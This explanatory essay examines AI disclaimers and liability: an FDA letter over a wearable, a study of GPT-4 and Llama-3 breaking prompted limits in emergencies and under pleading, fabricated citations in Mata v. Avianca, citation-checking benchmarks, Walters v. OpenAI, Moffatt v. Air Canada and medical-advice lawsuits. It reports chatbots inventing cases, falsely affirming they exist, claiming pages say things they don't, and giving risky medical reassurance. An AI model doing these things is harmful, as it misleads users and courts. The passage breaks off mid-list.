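The fitness company WHOOP sells a wearable device that estimates blood pressure. In a blog post about the feature, WHOOP warned in bold that it "is not a medical device and cannot diagnose or manage medical conditions", according to The FDA Group's *FDA Warning Letter Breakdown*. WHOOP argued that the feature encouraged a healthy lifestyle, a purpose the law excludes from its definition of a device.

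The FDA disagreed and sent the company a warning letter in July 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Gets FDA Warning on Blood Pressure Feature Marketing* (2025), the agency considered an estimate of blood pressure "inherently associated" with diagnosing high and low blood pressure. It also rejected the idea that the feature was low-risk, reasoning that a wrong reading could delay treatment or lead someone to go without it, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Warning Letter to Fitness Wearable Sponsor Signals Increased Agency Focus* (2025).

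The FDA later dropped the letter, according to SGB Media's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature*, so the case is weak evidence that such products are devices. It does show that a prominent disclaimer didn't stop the agency from looking at what the product does. The case is also an imperfect guide to chatbots, because estimating blood pressure is a single function with an obvious medical use, whereas a general assistant may answer a question about a swollen calf among unrelated requests for recipes or poems.

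### Telling a model not to act like a device

A company could try to control a model's behaviour as well as its label, by instructing it to stay within the FDA's conditions. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested this on 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Llama-3. They told each model that it was a decision-support tool in a doctor's office, without FDA authorisation, and that it could offer recommendations to a professional but not a specific diagnosis or treatment directive, especially in an emergency. In a second version of the prompt, they added 48 examples from the FDA's 2022 guidance.

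The researchers then asked about preventive care, and then about an emergency: a cardiac arrest, sepsis, a severe allergic reaction, a stroke or an opioid overdose. Finally, they pleaded with the model as a "desperate intern" who didn't know what to do. The table shows how often the final answer was "device-like", meaning that it gave the kind of specific directive the prompt had ruled out. Each percentage represents 25 answers, because the researchers ran each of the five scenarios five times.

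| Request | GPT-4, rules only | GPT-4, with examples | Llama-3, rules only | Llama-3, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 100% | 52% | 52% |
| Desperate intern | 80% | 68% | 36% | 76% |

Neither prompt reliably kept the models within the rules in an emergency, and the plea was mostly unnecessary to get them to break the rules. The rates are imprecise because they come from only five scenarios, and newer models may follow such instructions better. The FDA's 2026 changes probably wouldn't alter the main result, because the cases were urgent and urgency still counts under the fourth condition.

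The 0% for Llama-3 on preventive care leaves out four answers that initially broke the rules. Their text appeared on the screen before an apology replaced it, which suggests a filter running asynchronously.

Weissman and colleagues measured what the models wrote, but the legal test is what a product is for. They list this among the study's limitations, since neither company offered its model for clinical decisions. The results don't establish that GPT-4 or Llama-3 was legally a device, but they do show that a company can't safely assume a model will stick to its stated purpose, even when the prompt specifies that purpose.

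Device-like output isn't always harmful. The researchers judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate, which is hard to reconcile with their own examples. Llama-3 recommended aspirin for an opioid overdose, which aspirin doesn't treat, and for a stroke, where it can be dangerous if the cause is bleeding. But GPT-4 recommended naloxone for the overdose, which bystanders can give and which can save a life. A filter that enforced the prompt's rules perfectly would have blocked that answer too.

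## Fabricated citations in legal filings: a warning compared with a check

Chatbots that write legal arguments sometimes cite court decisions that don't exist. A warning can alert lawyers to this, and anyone with access to a legal database can look up a decision to check that it exists. In the first well-known case, the chatbot displayed a warning and a lawyer searched for one of the fake decisions, but they still reached the judge.

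### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a serving cart had hit his knee during a flight. Avianca asked a federal court in Manhattan to dismiss the claim because he had missed a two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on air travel. In March 2023, Mata's lawyers replied that Avianca's bankruptcy had paused the deadline, and they cited court decisions in support, six of which ChatGPT had invented.

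According to the judge's ruling, *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023), Steven Schwartz, who wrote the reply, told the court he had assumed ChatGPT was "like a super search engine". His colleague Peter LoDuca checked the filing only for style and grammar, then signed it under penalty of perjury without reading any of the cases. When Avianca's lawyers couldn't find the decisions and the judge ordered copies, Schwartz went back to ChatGPT and submitted the excerpts it generated.

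Castel imposed a single $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to each judge named as an author of the fake opinions. Castel saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, and wrote that the case would have looked quite different if the lawyers had admitted the problem when Avianca first raised it.

### The warning and the failed search

According to *Memorandum of Law* (Maulsby, Minkoff and Alger, 2023), the brief that Schwartz's own lawyers filed, ChatGPT's homepage warned that it "may occasionally generate incorrect information". The lawyers understood that first-time users saw additional warnings. Schwartz had used ChatGPT once or twice before, when his children showed it to him, and didn't remember seeing any.

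The brief argues that the homepage warning could apply to almost any web search and wouldn't lead a reasonable person to expect invented cases. The argument is self-serving, but its point about the wording is fair. "Incorrect information" suggests a wrong date or a misread ruling, not an entire invented opinion with named judges, a docket number and quotations.

A clearer warning might not have helped, though, because at most it would have made Schwartz look the cases up, and he did look one up. He testified that he had searched for *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, one of the fakes, couldn't find it, and thought it might be unpublished or hard to access. Castel couldn't tell whether the search came before the first filing or only before the second, but either way Schwartz submitted the case afterwards without telling the court that he couldn't find it.

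He also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real. It replied that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on the two main commercial databases, Westlaw and LexisNexis. Maulsby and colleagues present this reply as a reason for his trust, but they also state that he already knew the case was fake when he asked, so it is unclear whether the reply misled him. Either way, the reply wasn't an independent check, because it came from the system that had invented the case.

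### How many cases courts have found

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-generated falsehoods, usually fake citations. It contained 2,334 cases in November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The database generally excludes mere allegations but includes some decisions where nobody confirmed the use of AI (Charlotin, *AI Hallucination Cases*). It also leaves out fakes that no judge noticed or wrote about, so the total can't show what share of filings contain fakes.

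The quarterly count fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 and then 376. The fourth quarter had 117 by 23 November, on pace for about 200, although later additions may raise that figure. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better AI models and tools. He also told Robert that there aren't many cases, all things considered.

A much larger search supports him on that point. Sobel, Liu and Park (2026), in *A Typology of Typos*, examined millions of filings from 2015 to 2025 and detected no spike in invalid case citations. One reason they give is that people often cite cases incorrectly too, so a few thousand invented cases could easily go undetected among ordinary typing errors.

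The evidence on whether newer models invent fewer cases is mixed. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight successive default versions of ChatGPT. About 25% of the citations from early versions were fake or had the wrong case name. The rate fell to 1.23% for a 2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in late 2025. If errors were independent, a brief with 15 citations would have a 17% chance of containing at least one fake at the lower rate and a 64% chance at the higher one. These tests don't contradict Charlotin's explanation, because the decline in his figures came after the last model tested.

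Recent decisions also involve falsehoods other than fake cases. In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, observed that the problem now often involves false quotations or statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). In September, New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer after ChatGPT invented police testimony in a murder appeal (The Jerusalem Post, *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*). Looking up every cited case wouldn't have exposed the invented testimony, because it was supposed to come from the trial record.

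### Three checks on a citation

The fake case in Mata's filing had the citation 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019). This means volume 925 of the third series of the Federal Reporter, page 1339, from the Eleventh Circuit appeals court. There are three things to check:

1. **Format.** Does the citation have a volume, a reporter, a page, a court and a year in the right order? *Varghese* does, so it passes.
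2. **Existence.** Is there a case with this name at this place? *Varghese* fails, because the page belongs to *J.D. v. Azar*, from a different court.
3. **Support.** Does the case back up the claim? There is no real *Varghese* opinion to read, so it fails here too.

The fake *Varghese* opinion cited real cases, including *In re Rimstat*, as if they dealt with the pause that bankruptcy puts on lawsuits. *Rimstat*'s name and citation are correct, but the decision is about penalties for lawyers' misconduct and doesn't discuss that pause. The table compares *Varghese* and *Rimstat* with a case that Castel accepted as properly cited.

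| Citation | Right format | Exists | Supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, 925 F.3d 1339 | Yes | No | No |
| *In re Rimstat*, 212 F.3d 1039 | Yes | Yes | No |
| *Ashcroft v. Iqbal*, 556 U.S. 662 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The existence check has to match the case name with the citation number, because a search for either one alone can find a real case. ChatGPT also cited *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* at 516 F.3d 1237. The Supreme Court did decide a case called *Zicherman*, but it is at 516 U.S. 217, and the citation ChatGPT gave is for a different case, involving the Miccosukee Tribe.

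A corrected brief can also pass a form check while still containing the falsehood. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, opponents pointed out fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions in a brief that a lawyer had revised with AI. The lawyer filed a corrected version the next day. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, it dropped the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. The court issued its opinion on sanctions in November 2026.

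### What software can check

A simple pattern can check a citation's format, but that is almost no use against chatbots, which are good at imitating it. To check whether a citation exists, developers can use the lookup service of CourtListener, a free database of court records run by the non-profit Free Law Project. The service compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million citations and flags those it can't find, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

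A failed lookup doesn't prove that a case is fake, because no free database is complete. In Liu and colleagues' test, CourtListener returned nothing for 132 correct citations. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of these as fabricated, while GPT-5, which more often searched elsewhere first, flagged 25.0%. The same problem affects citations outside law. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), automatic lookup matched human labels on only 46% of a hand-checked sample, partly because it couldn't distinguish nonexistent works from ones its sources didn't cover.

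Checking whether a source supports a claim is harder than checking whether the source exists. The best-known error rates for commercial legal research tools, 17% to 33%, come from a Stanford-led study by Magesh and colleagues, which UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites. The tests date from 2024, so the rates are a poor guide to current products. But the study's main lesson, that a tool can retrieve real documents and still make false claims about them, continues to hold.

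Newer tests measure whether AI can check citations that someone else wrote. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, took real citations from court opinions and legal briefs and altered some of them. The easiest alteration replaced the cited case with an unrelated case, and a harder one replaced it with another case cited in the same document. The hardest kept the right case but changed the page. The models received the text of the cited page or case, so they only had to judge whether it supported the claim. The table gives results for court opinions.

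| Model | Unrelated case caught | Related case caught | Wrong page caught | Valid citations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2% | 81.2% | 36.5% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 88.5% | 56.3% | 11.0% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 99.8% | 90.3% | 59.8% | 13.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 91.6% | 60.6% | 34.9% |

A wrong page is often a minor mistake, since the right passage may be elsewhere in the same case. The related-case results are probably closer to what happens when a chatbot cites a real decision for a claim it doesn't support. Some altered citations may also have supported the claim by chance, which would make the models look slightly worse than they are.

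Suppose a brief has 40 citations, and two of them are to real, related cases that don't support the argument. On average, GPT-5.4 would catch 1.8 of those two and wrongly flag about 5 of the other 38. A lawyer who read only the flagged cases would read about 7 instead of 40. But if the misses are independent, nearly one in five such briefs would still contain a bad citation that the tool missed, so it is useful for deciding which cases to read first, but skipping the rest is risky.

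The models' explanations could make the misses worse. In one example, the claim included a quotation about judging statements in context, but the cited page was about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and wrote that the page "explicitly says" something it didn't. GPT-5 invented support like this for about two-thirds of the wrong pages it missed, and a busy lawyer could easily take it as confirmation.

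An ordinary text search would have caught many of these errors, although it would also have flagged quotations that a lawyer had properly shortened. When GPT-5 missed a wrong page and the claim included a quotation, the quoted words were absent from the page 92% of the time. Verma also tried telling the models to check for the quoted words. GPT-5.4 then caught 73.2% of wrong pages, up from 59.8%, but wrongly flagged 19.5% of valid citations, up from 13.1%.

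Liu and colleagues gave models a broader task, with search tools and excerpts that could contain any of five kinds of error. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, but only 40.8% of the passages it flagged contained one. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, found fewer errors (62.8%), but 76.1% of its flags were correct. The share of correct flags would probably be lower in practice, because the researchers had put errors in half of the excerpts. GPT-5 found only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers, partly because free databases often lack the official ones.

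Lawyers also need to know which of these checks their software performs. Lawyers for the insurer State Farm admitted that eight filings cited nonexistent authorities. The lawyer who had used the AI mistakenly believed that it was connected to her firm's Westlaw subscription and checked citations itself, according to Brinsa in *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*.

### The professional rules

Lawyers had to check their citations long before chatbots existed. Under Rule 11 of the federal court rules, anyone who signs a filing certifies that its legal arguments have a basis in law, to the best of their knowledge "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". The rule also covers people who represent themselves.

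The American Bar Association applied the existing ethics rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024. The opinion is advisory, and each state sets its own binding rules. Under the opinion, lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and can't do. How much they must verify depends on the tool and the task, so a list of ideas for a cross-examination may need less checking than a summary of the law. Before filing anything in court, lawyers must review AI output, including the citations, and correct its errors, so they must check that each cited source supports the point it is cited for as well as that it exists.

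Some courts went further and required a certificate. In May 2023, while *Mata* was still pending, Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, ordered lawyers to certify either that generative AI had drafted no part of a filing or that a person had checked the AI's text against printed reports or a traditional legal database. The Fifth Circuit proposed a similar rule later that year but decided in 2024 not to adopt it.

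A 2026 amendment to one state's court rules requires filers to verify that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library. Read literally, the rule might allow the *Rimstat* citation, because the case exists and its name, volume and page are correct. A lawyer who cited it for the bankruptcy argument would still be accountable under the older duties.

### Is a certificate just another disclaimer?

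Critics can say that a certificate has the same weakness as a disclaimer, because it looks the same on a careful brief as on a careless one. *Mata* is good evidence for this view, since LoDuca signed a declaration under penalty of perjury, which is about as solemn as a certificate can be, without opening a single case. A later case in Alabama is also discouraging. According to Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*, a lawyer who learned that he had cited an invented precedent promised it wouldn't happen again, and then it did.

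A certificate, however, makes a particular person responsible. ChatGPT's warning left the risk with whoever used the answer, and OpenAI faced no consequences in *Mata* when the answer was false, whereas LoDuca's signature exposed him to a penalty.

A certificate can also make a penalty easier to impose. When a judge in *Mata*'s circuit raises Rule 11 sanctions without a request from the other side, the judge has to find bad faith, not just carelessness. Schwartz's defence was that he didn't know ChatGPT could invent cases. A lawyer who certifies that he looked up every case when he looked up none can't use that defence, because he knows the certificate is false.

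It is less clear whether the threat of penalties makes lawyers check. Suppose a lawyer who skips the check has a 1 in 20 chance of being caught and fined $3,000. The expected fine is $150, which may be less than the cost of the time needed to read the cases. The damage to a lawyer's reputation could be much greater, but sanctions have been in the news since 2023 and courts still logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026. National Magazine (2026), a Canadian legal publication, makes a similar complaint about measures aimed at users. Canadian decisions that identified fictitious citations rose from 7 in 2024 to 80 in 2025, with another 51 by mid-April 2026. Neither set of figures shows how many cases there would have been without the penalties.

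Penalties also vary among the lawyers responsible. In a recent Delaware case, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over AI-generated authorities, but fined only two of them $3,000. The third, the local lawyer, had received the brief at the last minute and accepted responsibility for its errors, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. LoDuca, who had also relied on a colleague's research, was penalised after he stood by the fake cases and lied about a vacation to get more time.

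So a certificate is more than a disclaimer but less than a check, though it comes closer to a check when it requires specific work. A lawyer who hasn't opened a single case can sign "I take responsibility for this filing", but would have to lie to sign a list that gives, for each citation, the database used and the person who read the cited page. A court could also ask for a link to each decision in a recognised database, which a clerk can test in seconds. Copies of the decisions alone aren't enough, because the copies can be fabricated too. The judge in *Mata* received opinions written by ChatGPT.

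### People without a lawyer

Most cases in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves, although more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to Hicks. Someone who can't afford a lawyer may be unable to follow the advice to "consult an attorney".

Suppose a tenant has five days to respond to an eviction notice and asks an assistant what to do. If it refuses to discuss legal matters, she may miss the deadline and lose her home without a hearing. A full answer with a standard disclaimer would do her less harm, but the disclaimer wouldn't identify which part of the answer might be wrong. The assistant would help her more by explaining where to file the response, how to confirm the deadline with the court, and where to find free legal help.

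The argument against blanket refusals doesn't justify unchecked answers. A false statement about the deadline could hurt the tenant more than it would hurt a lawyer's client, because nobody else is likely to catch it. She could also be penalized for fake citations. Liu and colleagues worry that if courts keep raising penalties without making cases easier to check, people without lawyers may give up on AI while professionals continue to benefit from it. Ochsner reports in *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* that Charlotin still thinks AI has improved access to justice, despite cataloguing the failures.

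Checking is harder for her than for most lawyers. Liu and colleagues note that commercial databases charge up to $100 per query, and the official federal system charges by the page. Even Schwartz's firm had no Westlaw or LexisNexis subscription, and a billing error had cut off its access to federal cases on a cheaper service. But he could have used Westlaw at a bar association library, as his lawyers admitted. In Canada, a free public database covers the courts of every province, and one tribunal said that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search".

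An assistant could do part of this work before it displays an answer. Hicks describes a connector that lets several popular assistants search CourtListener for real cases. A post-processing filter could look up each citation, link the ones it finds and remove any whose name and number belong to different cases. It should label a citation it can't find as unconfirmed, not fake, or the tenant might drop a real case that would have helped her. She would still have to read the linked decisions to see whether they support her, which is the part people most need a lawyer for.

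## Disclaimers in court: Walters v. OpenAI and later disputes

In *Mata*, the judge penalised the lawyers who had filed fabricated material from ChatGPT, and OpenAI wasn't a party. Mark Walters, an American radio host and gun-rights commentator, sued OpenAI itself for defamation in Georgia in June 2023. ChatGPT had generated a false statement for a journalist that Walters was being sued for embezzlement. OpenAI won in May 2025, partly because of its disclaimers.

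### An invented lawsuit

The journalist, Frederick Riehl, was researching a real lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, against the attorney general of Washington State. On 3 May 2023, he gave ChatGPT a link to the complaint and asked for a summary. ChatGPT first replied that it couldn't open the link, and it produced the false story only after further requests, according to ABA Journal.

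Walters' lawyers describe ChatGPT's output in *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), a court filing available from Law360. ChatGPT wrote that Walters was the foundation's former treasurer and chief financial officer, and that its founder was suing him for defrauding it. It said he had spent the foundation's money on himself and altered bank statements to hide this. It also supplied the full text of a complaint, *Gottlieb v. Walters*. No such case exists, and Walters never held either post.

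### The warnings and what the journalist knew

OpenAI listed its warnings in another filing available from Law360. Below the box where Riehl typed his questions, a notice read "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts." A login message warned of incorrect information and stated that the system "is not intended to give advice". The terms of use made users responsible for checking and revising any text before publishing it.

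ChatGPT also gave Riehl warnings specific to his request. According to AEI, a US think tank, the chatbot told him that it could not access the internet or the linked complaint, and that it had no information about the period when the foundation filed it.

Riehl had good reasons of his own to be suspicious. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, he had already seen ChatGPT give "flat-out fictional responses", and he had the real complaint to compare with the answer. Goldman points out in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that Riehl also sat on the foundation's board. He would probably have heard if its treasurer had stolen from it. Within about 90 minutes he established that the story was false, and he never published it.

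### Three grounds for the ruling

Judge Cason granted summary judgment, deciding the case without a trial because no disputed fact could change the result. According to *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026), she gave three independent reasons.

First, Cason held that ChatGPT's answer had no defamatory meaning because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have understood it as describing actual facts about Walters. Georgia defamation law requires a statement that someone could reasonably understand that way, as Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains.

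Second, Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault. He offered no evidence of what a careful publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, or that OpenAI had done less. He argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it invents facts. Cason rejected this because it would replace negligence with strict liability, making OpenAI liable for every error no matter how much care it took.

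Cason also classed Walters as a public figure, so Walters had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. His lawyers used the disclaimers as their evidence, much as the privacy group noyb treated OpenAI's warnings as an admission. Walters's lawyers compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who begins, "I don't know if this is true or not, but…" Unlike a gossip, who chooses which rumour to pass on, nobody at OpenAI knew about this statement before Riehl read it. Cason counted the warnings in OpenAI's favour, as part of its efforts to prevent errors. OpenAI's expert called those efforts industry-leading, and Walters presented no evidence to the contrary.

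Third, Walters could not recover damages. He admitted that the story had caused him no losses, and he couldn't claim punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction.

### How much the disclaimer mattered

The table lists the facts behind the first ground and how many other users they would apply to.

| Fact about Riehl | Would it apply to other users? |
|---|---|
| He saw OpenAI's general warnings | Yes, nearly all |
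| ChatGPT told him it couldn't open the link and lacked information from that period | Only in similar conversations |
| He had seen ChatGPT invent things before | Many |
| He had the real complaint | Few |
| He found out within 90 minutes that the story was false | Few |

Only the general warnings are automatic disclaimers, and Cason didn't have to decide whether they would have been enough by themselves. They also contributed to the second ground, but the third had nothing to do with them, so OpenAI would have won without displaying any warning if each ground was sufficient. The warnings also didn't end the case early, since the court refused to dismiss it in January 2024. Goldman thinks Walters should never have sued, and concludes that such a weak case offers only limited lessons about AI companies' liability.

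Cason reasoned that a user like Riehl would not have believed the story "without attempting to verify it". The earlier experiments suggest that this is optimistic as a prediction about most users. But the legal test is how a reasonable reader would understand the statement, not how many readers would check it.

### A reader who believes the answer

Suppose a bank employee asks an assistant about Ben Morgan, reads a false claim that he embezzled from his last employer, and refuses him a loan. She has never noticed an assistant inventing anything, and this one searches the web, so its answer doesn't include a cutoff date. Of the facts in the table, only the general warnings apply here. Morgan has also lost the loan, and as a private person he needs to prove only negligence.

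The need for evidence of fault is the part of the ruling most likely to carry over. Morgan would still have to show what a careful company would have done differently. He could hire an expert, as Walters should have, but Goldman notes that OpenAI is so dominant that it more or less sets the industry standard a court would judge it by.

A ruling by a county trial court doesn't bind other courts, and its reasoning may become less persuasive over time. Tedone expects more people to treat AI answers as authoritative as the technology improves, despite disclaimers. If an assistant is right 999 times out of 1,000, a reasonable reader will usually believe it, and a notice that it "can make mistakes" is weak evidence that she should have doubted the answer. Greater accuracy could therefore weaken the disclaimer as a defence, although fewer people would have reason to sue.

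Morgan never saw the warning. It could protect him only if the bank employee acted on it, so it is hard to argue that he accepted the risk.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A Canadian tribunal had already ruled in February 2024 in favour of a customer who believed a chatbot's incorrect answer. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that customers could claim the discount after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to the airline's policy, which did not allow claims after the trip.

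In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024) found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, a false or misleading statement, a lack of reasonable care in making it, reasonable reliance by the customer, and a resulting loss. Air Canada argued that it wasn't responsible for information from its chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct policy on another page of the site. Rivers replied that the airline hadn't explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages.

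The link in the Air Canada chatbot's reply was a better safeguard than ChatGPT's "check important info" notice because it led to the right answer, but it protected neither the customer nor the company. The main difference between Moffatt and Riehl is that Moffatt believed the chatbot and lost money as a result. Air Canada was also describing its own prices, which customers expect an airline to know, whereas OpenAI has no special knowledge of Walters' career.

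The decision doesn't settle whether a clear disclaimer would have protected the airline from liability. Air Canada said its contract terms were a defence but never produced them, so Rivers held that it hadn't proved this defence. Air Canada also gave no information about how the chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have used a language model.

### The medical-advice suits

In 2026, several people sued OpenAI over medical advice from ChatGPT. Their claims are allegations, not findings.

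In May, the parents of Sam Nelson, who died of an overdose, alleged that ChatGPT had practised medicine without a licence by recommending doses to him, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*. David Rosenthal alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medications and doses before he entered hospital with mental health problems, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*. Other parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter to cut back the epilepsy medication that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

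Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), filed in July for Scott Winters, a pastor, gives the most detailed account of warnings becoming less frequent. In October 2024, Winters asked ChatGPT about a numb thigh, and it told him to consult a healthcare provider. He alleges that ChatGPT gave this advice less often as he used it more, and that by March 2025 it was giving him a daily dosing schedule for supplements.

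In June, Winters had dizzy spells, one of which forced him to stop a church service. He alleges that ChatGPT diagnosed a disorder of the nervous system, encouraged him to stay in his recliner, and wrote that his condition would be serious only after eight to ten more episodes. On 13 July 2025, an ambulance took him to hospital with massive blood clots in both lungs, hours after ChatGPT had described tenderness in his groin as "not something dangerous". According to the complaint, his doctors blamed the clots on his immobility and thought smaller clots might have caused the earlier dizziness.

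The "disclaimers" that Winters says disappeared were mostly referrals. The only warning he accepts that OpenAI gave with the product is the general label, "can make mistakes. Check important info". If his account is accurate, a check that the label was present would have passed while the more useful referrals faded. The studies that count disclaimers in answers to single questions would also have missed the change, because it happened over months of conversation.

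Winters claims that adequate warnings would have made him more sceptical. That may be hard to prove, since even much blunter warnings than ChatGPT's label had little effect in the earlier experiments. By his own account, members of his church thought he was crazy not to go to hospital, and he still followed ChatGPT. OpenAI could argue that no warning would have persuaded him if they couldn't. But the same evidence makes it difficult for OpenAI to claim that its label protected him.

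His claim that the product was badly designed avoids this problem. He argues that OpenAI could have ended dangerous medical conversations, since it already blocks requests for copyrighted song lyrics. But ending every conversation about symptoms would deprive other people of useful answers. A better safeguard would flag that a man who has barely moved for weeks and now has groin pain urgently needs a doctor.

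Winters also relies on two California licensing laws. One prohibits practising medicine without a certificate. The other, AB 489, bans AI systems from implying that a licensed person is giving the advice. AB 489 took effect in January 2026, almost six months after his hospital admission, so it seems a weak basis for his own damages. His examples also mostly show ChatGPT sounding like a doctor without claiming to be one.

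### OpenAI's response and its terms

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and should never replace medical care, according to Quartz (2026). He pointed to the company's terms of service and said newer models are better at recognising when someone needs medical attention. Of the suit over Nelson's death, he said Nelson had used a version of ChatGPT that is no longer available, according to ABA Journal's *Parents accuse ChatGPT of assisting in son's drug-induced death*.

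The terms may help OpenAI less than it hopes. Winters alleges that in October 2025 the company banned the use of ChatGPT for personalised medical advice without a licensed professional's involvement. But in January 2026 it launched ChatGPT Health. His lawyers want the court to suspend it until independent evaluators review it.

Plaintiffs can also use a change in the terms against the company. According to ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*, the insurer Nippon Life is suing OpenAI because ChatGPT allegedly helped a woman file 21 motions in a case she had already settled. According to National Law Review, Nippon argues that a similar change, to the terms covering legal advice, shows that OpenAI recognised the danger and rewrote its terms instead of fixing its software. Winters will find this argument harder to use because the change he describes came after his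 injury. US courts generally don't accept later precautions as proof of earlier negligence, since companies might otherwise avoid taking them.

None of these complaints or reports records a ruling on whether the terms protect OpenAI.

### New York's S7263

A New York bill, S7263, would limit the use of disclaimers as a defence. Its original version, from April 2025, would have prohibited a chatbot from giving "any substantive response, information, or advice" that the law reserves for licensed professionals. People could have sued for their losses, and a notice that they were talking to an AI would not have removed liability, according to the law firm Dechert.

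Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) and the Business Council of New York State's *S.7263 (Gonzalez) / A.65450-A (Zaccaro)* both objected that the bill's wording reached far beyond impersonation. A company could be liable even if its chatbot clearly said it was an AI and never claimed a licence. The council wanted protection for such companies, particularly if the chatbot also referred people to a professional.

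The sponsor's argument was narrower than her bill. In *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots*, Gonzalez (2026) argued that it is already a crime for a person to pretend to hold a licence and that chatbots should face the same standard.

The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), is closer to that aim. It prohibits operators from knowingly letting a chatbot impersonate a licensed professional in a way that would be illegal for a person. Operators must also tell users that they are talking to an AI, in text at least as large as any other on the website, but this notice doesn't protect operators from liability under the bill.

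Under the amended bill, an operator whose chatbot claims to be a nurse couldn't defend itself by pointing to a banner that says "AI". But like AB 489, the bill probably wouldn't cover the dangerous toothache answer. It also exempts impersonation that results from a user intentionally circumventing the terms of service. A company whose terms prohibit requests for medical advice might try to use this exception against a user who simply asked for such advice.

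The amendment also removed the right to sue. Gonzalez had said in March that people should be able to seek damages, but only the state's attorney general could enforce the new version, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. An injured user would have to rely on other laws for compensation.

The bill is not law. The Senate sent it to the Rules Committee on 5 June 2026, and LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) showed no further action by early September. If the legislature doesn't pass it by the end of the year, when the session ends, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

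### Protecting the company and protecting the user

A disclaimer can help a company in court without making anyone safer. The table compares its effects in the three main cases.

| Case | Did the warning or link protect the company? | Did it protect the person at risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Walters | It helped | Unclear, because Riehl already distrusted ChatGPT |
| Moffatt | No | No |
| Winters | Undecided | No, by his account |

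To defend itself in court, a company mainly needs a broadly worded disclaimer and proof that the user saw it, but a warning prevents injury only if it changes what the user does. "Weeks in a chair can cause blood clots, so call a doctor about that pain today" might have saved Winters from intensive care. A company's lawyers might still prefer a vague disclaimer, because the specific warning looks more like medical advice.

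### Who should bear the risk?

People who think disclaimers are a fair way to allocate risk can argue as follows:

1. Nobody can build a language model that never makes mistakes.
2. A disclaimer tells users this before they rely on an answer.
3. Users know how much is at stake and can check the answers that matter.
4. If companies had to pay for every mistake, they would withdraw useful help.
5. Therefore, users who choose not to check should bear the loss.

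The first premise is true, and Cason's rejection of strict liability rests on it. The second is only partly true, since a general notice doesn't tell users which answer is wrong. The third fits Riehl, who had the complaint in front of him, but not Winters, who would have needed a scan to discover the clots, although he could have seen a doctor. It doesn't apply to people like Walters, whose reputation depends on whether somebody else checks. The fourth is a good argument against strict liability, but not against requiring reasonable care.

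Critics can argue that disclaimers let companies profit from reliance they officially discourage:

1. Companies design and promote assistants for people to rely on, including for health questions.
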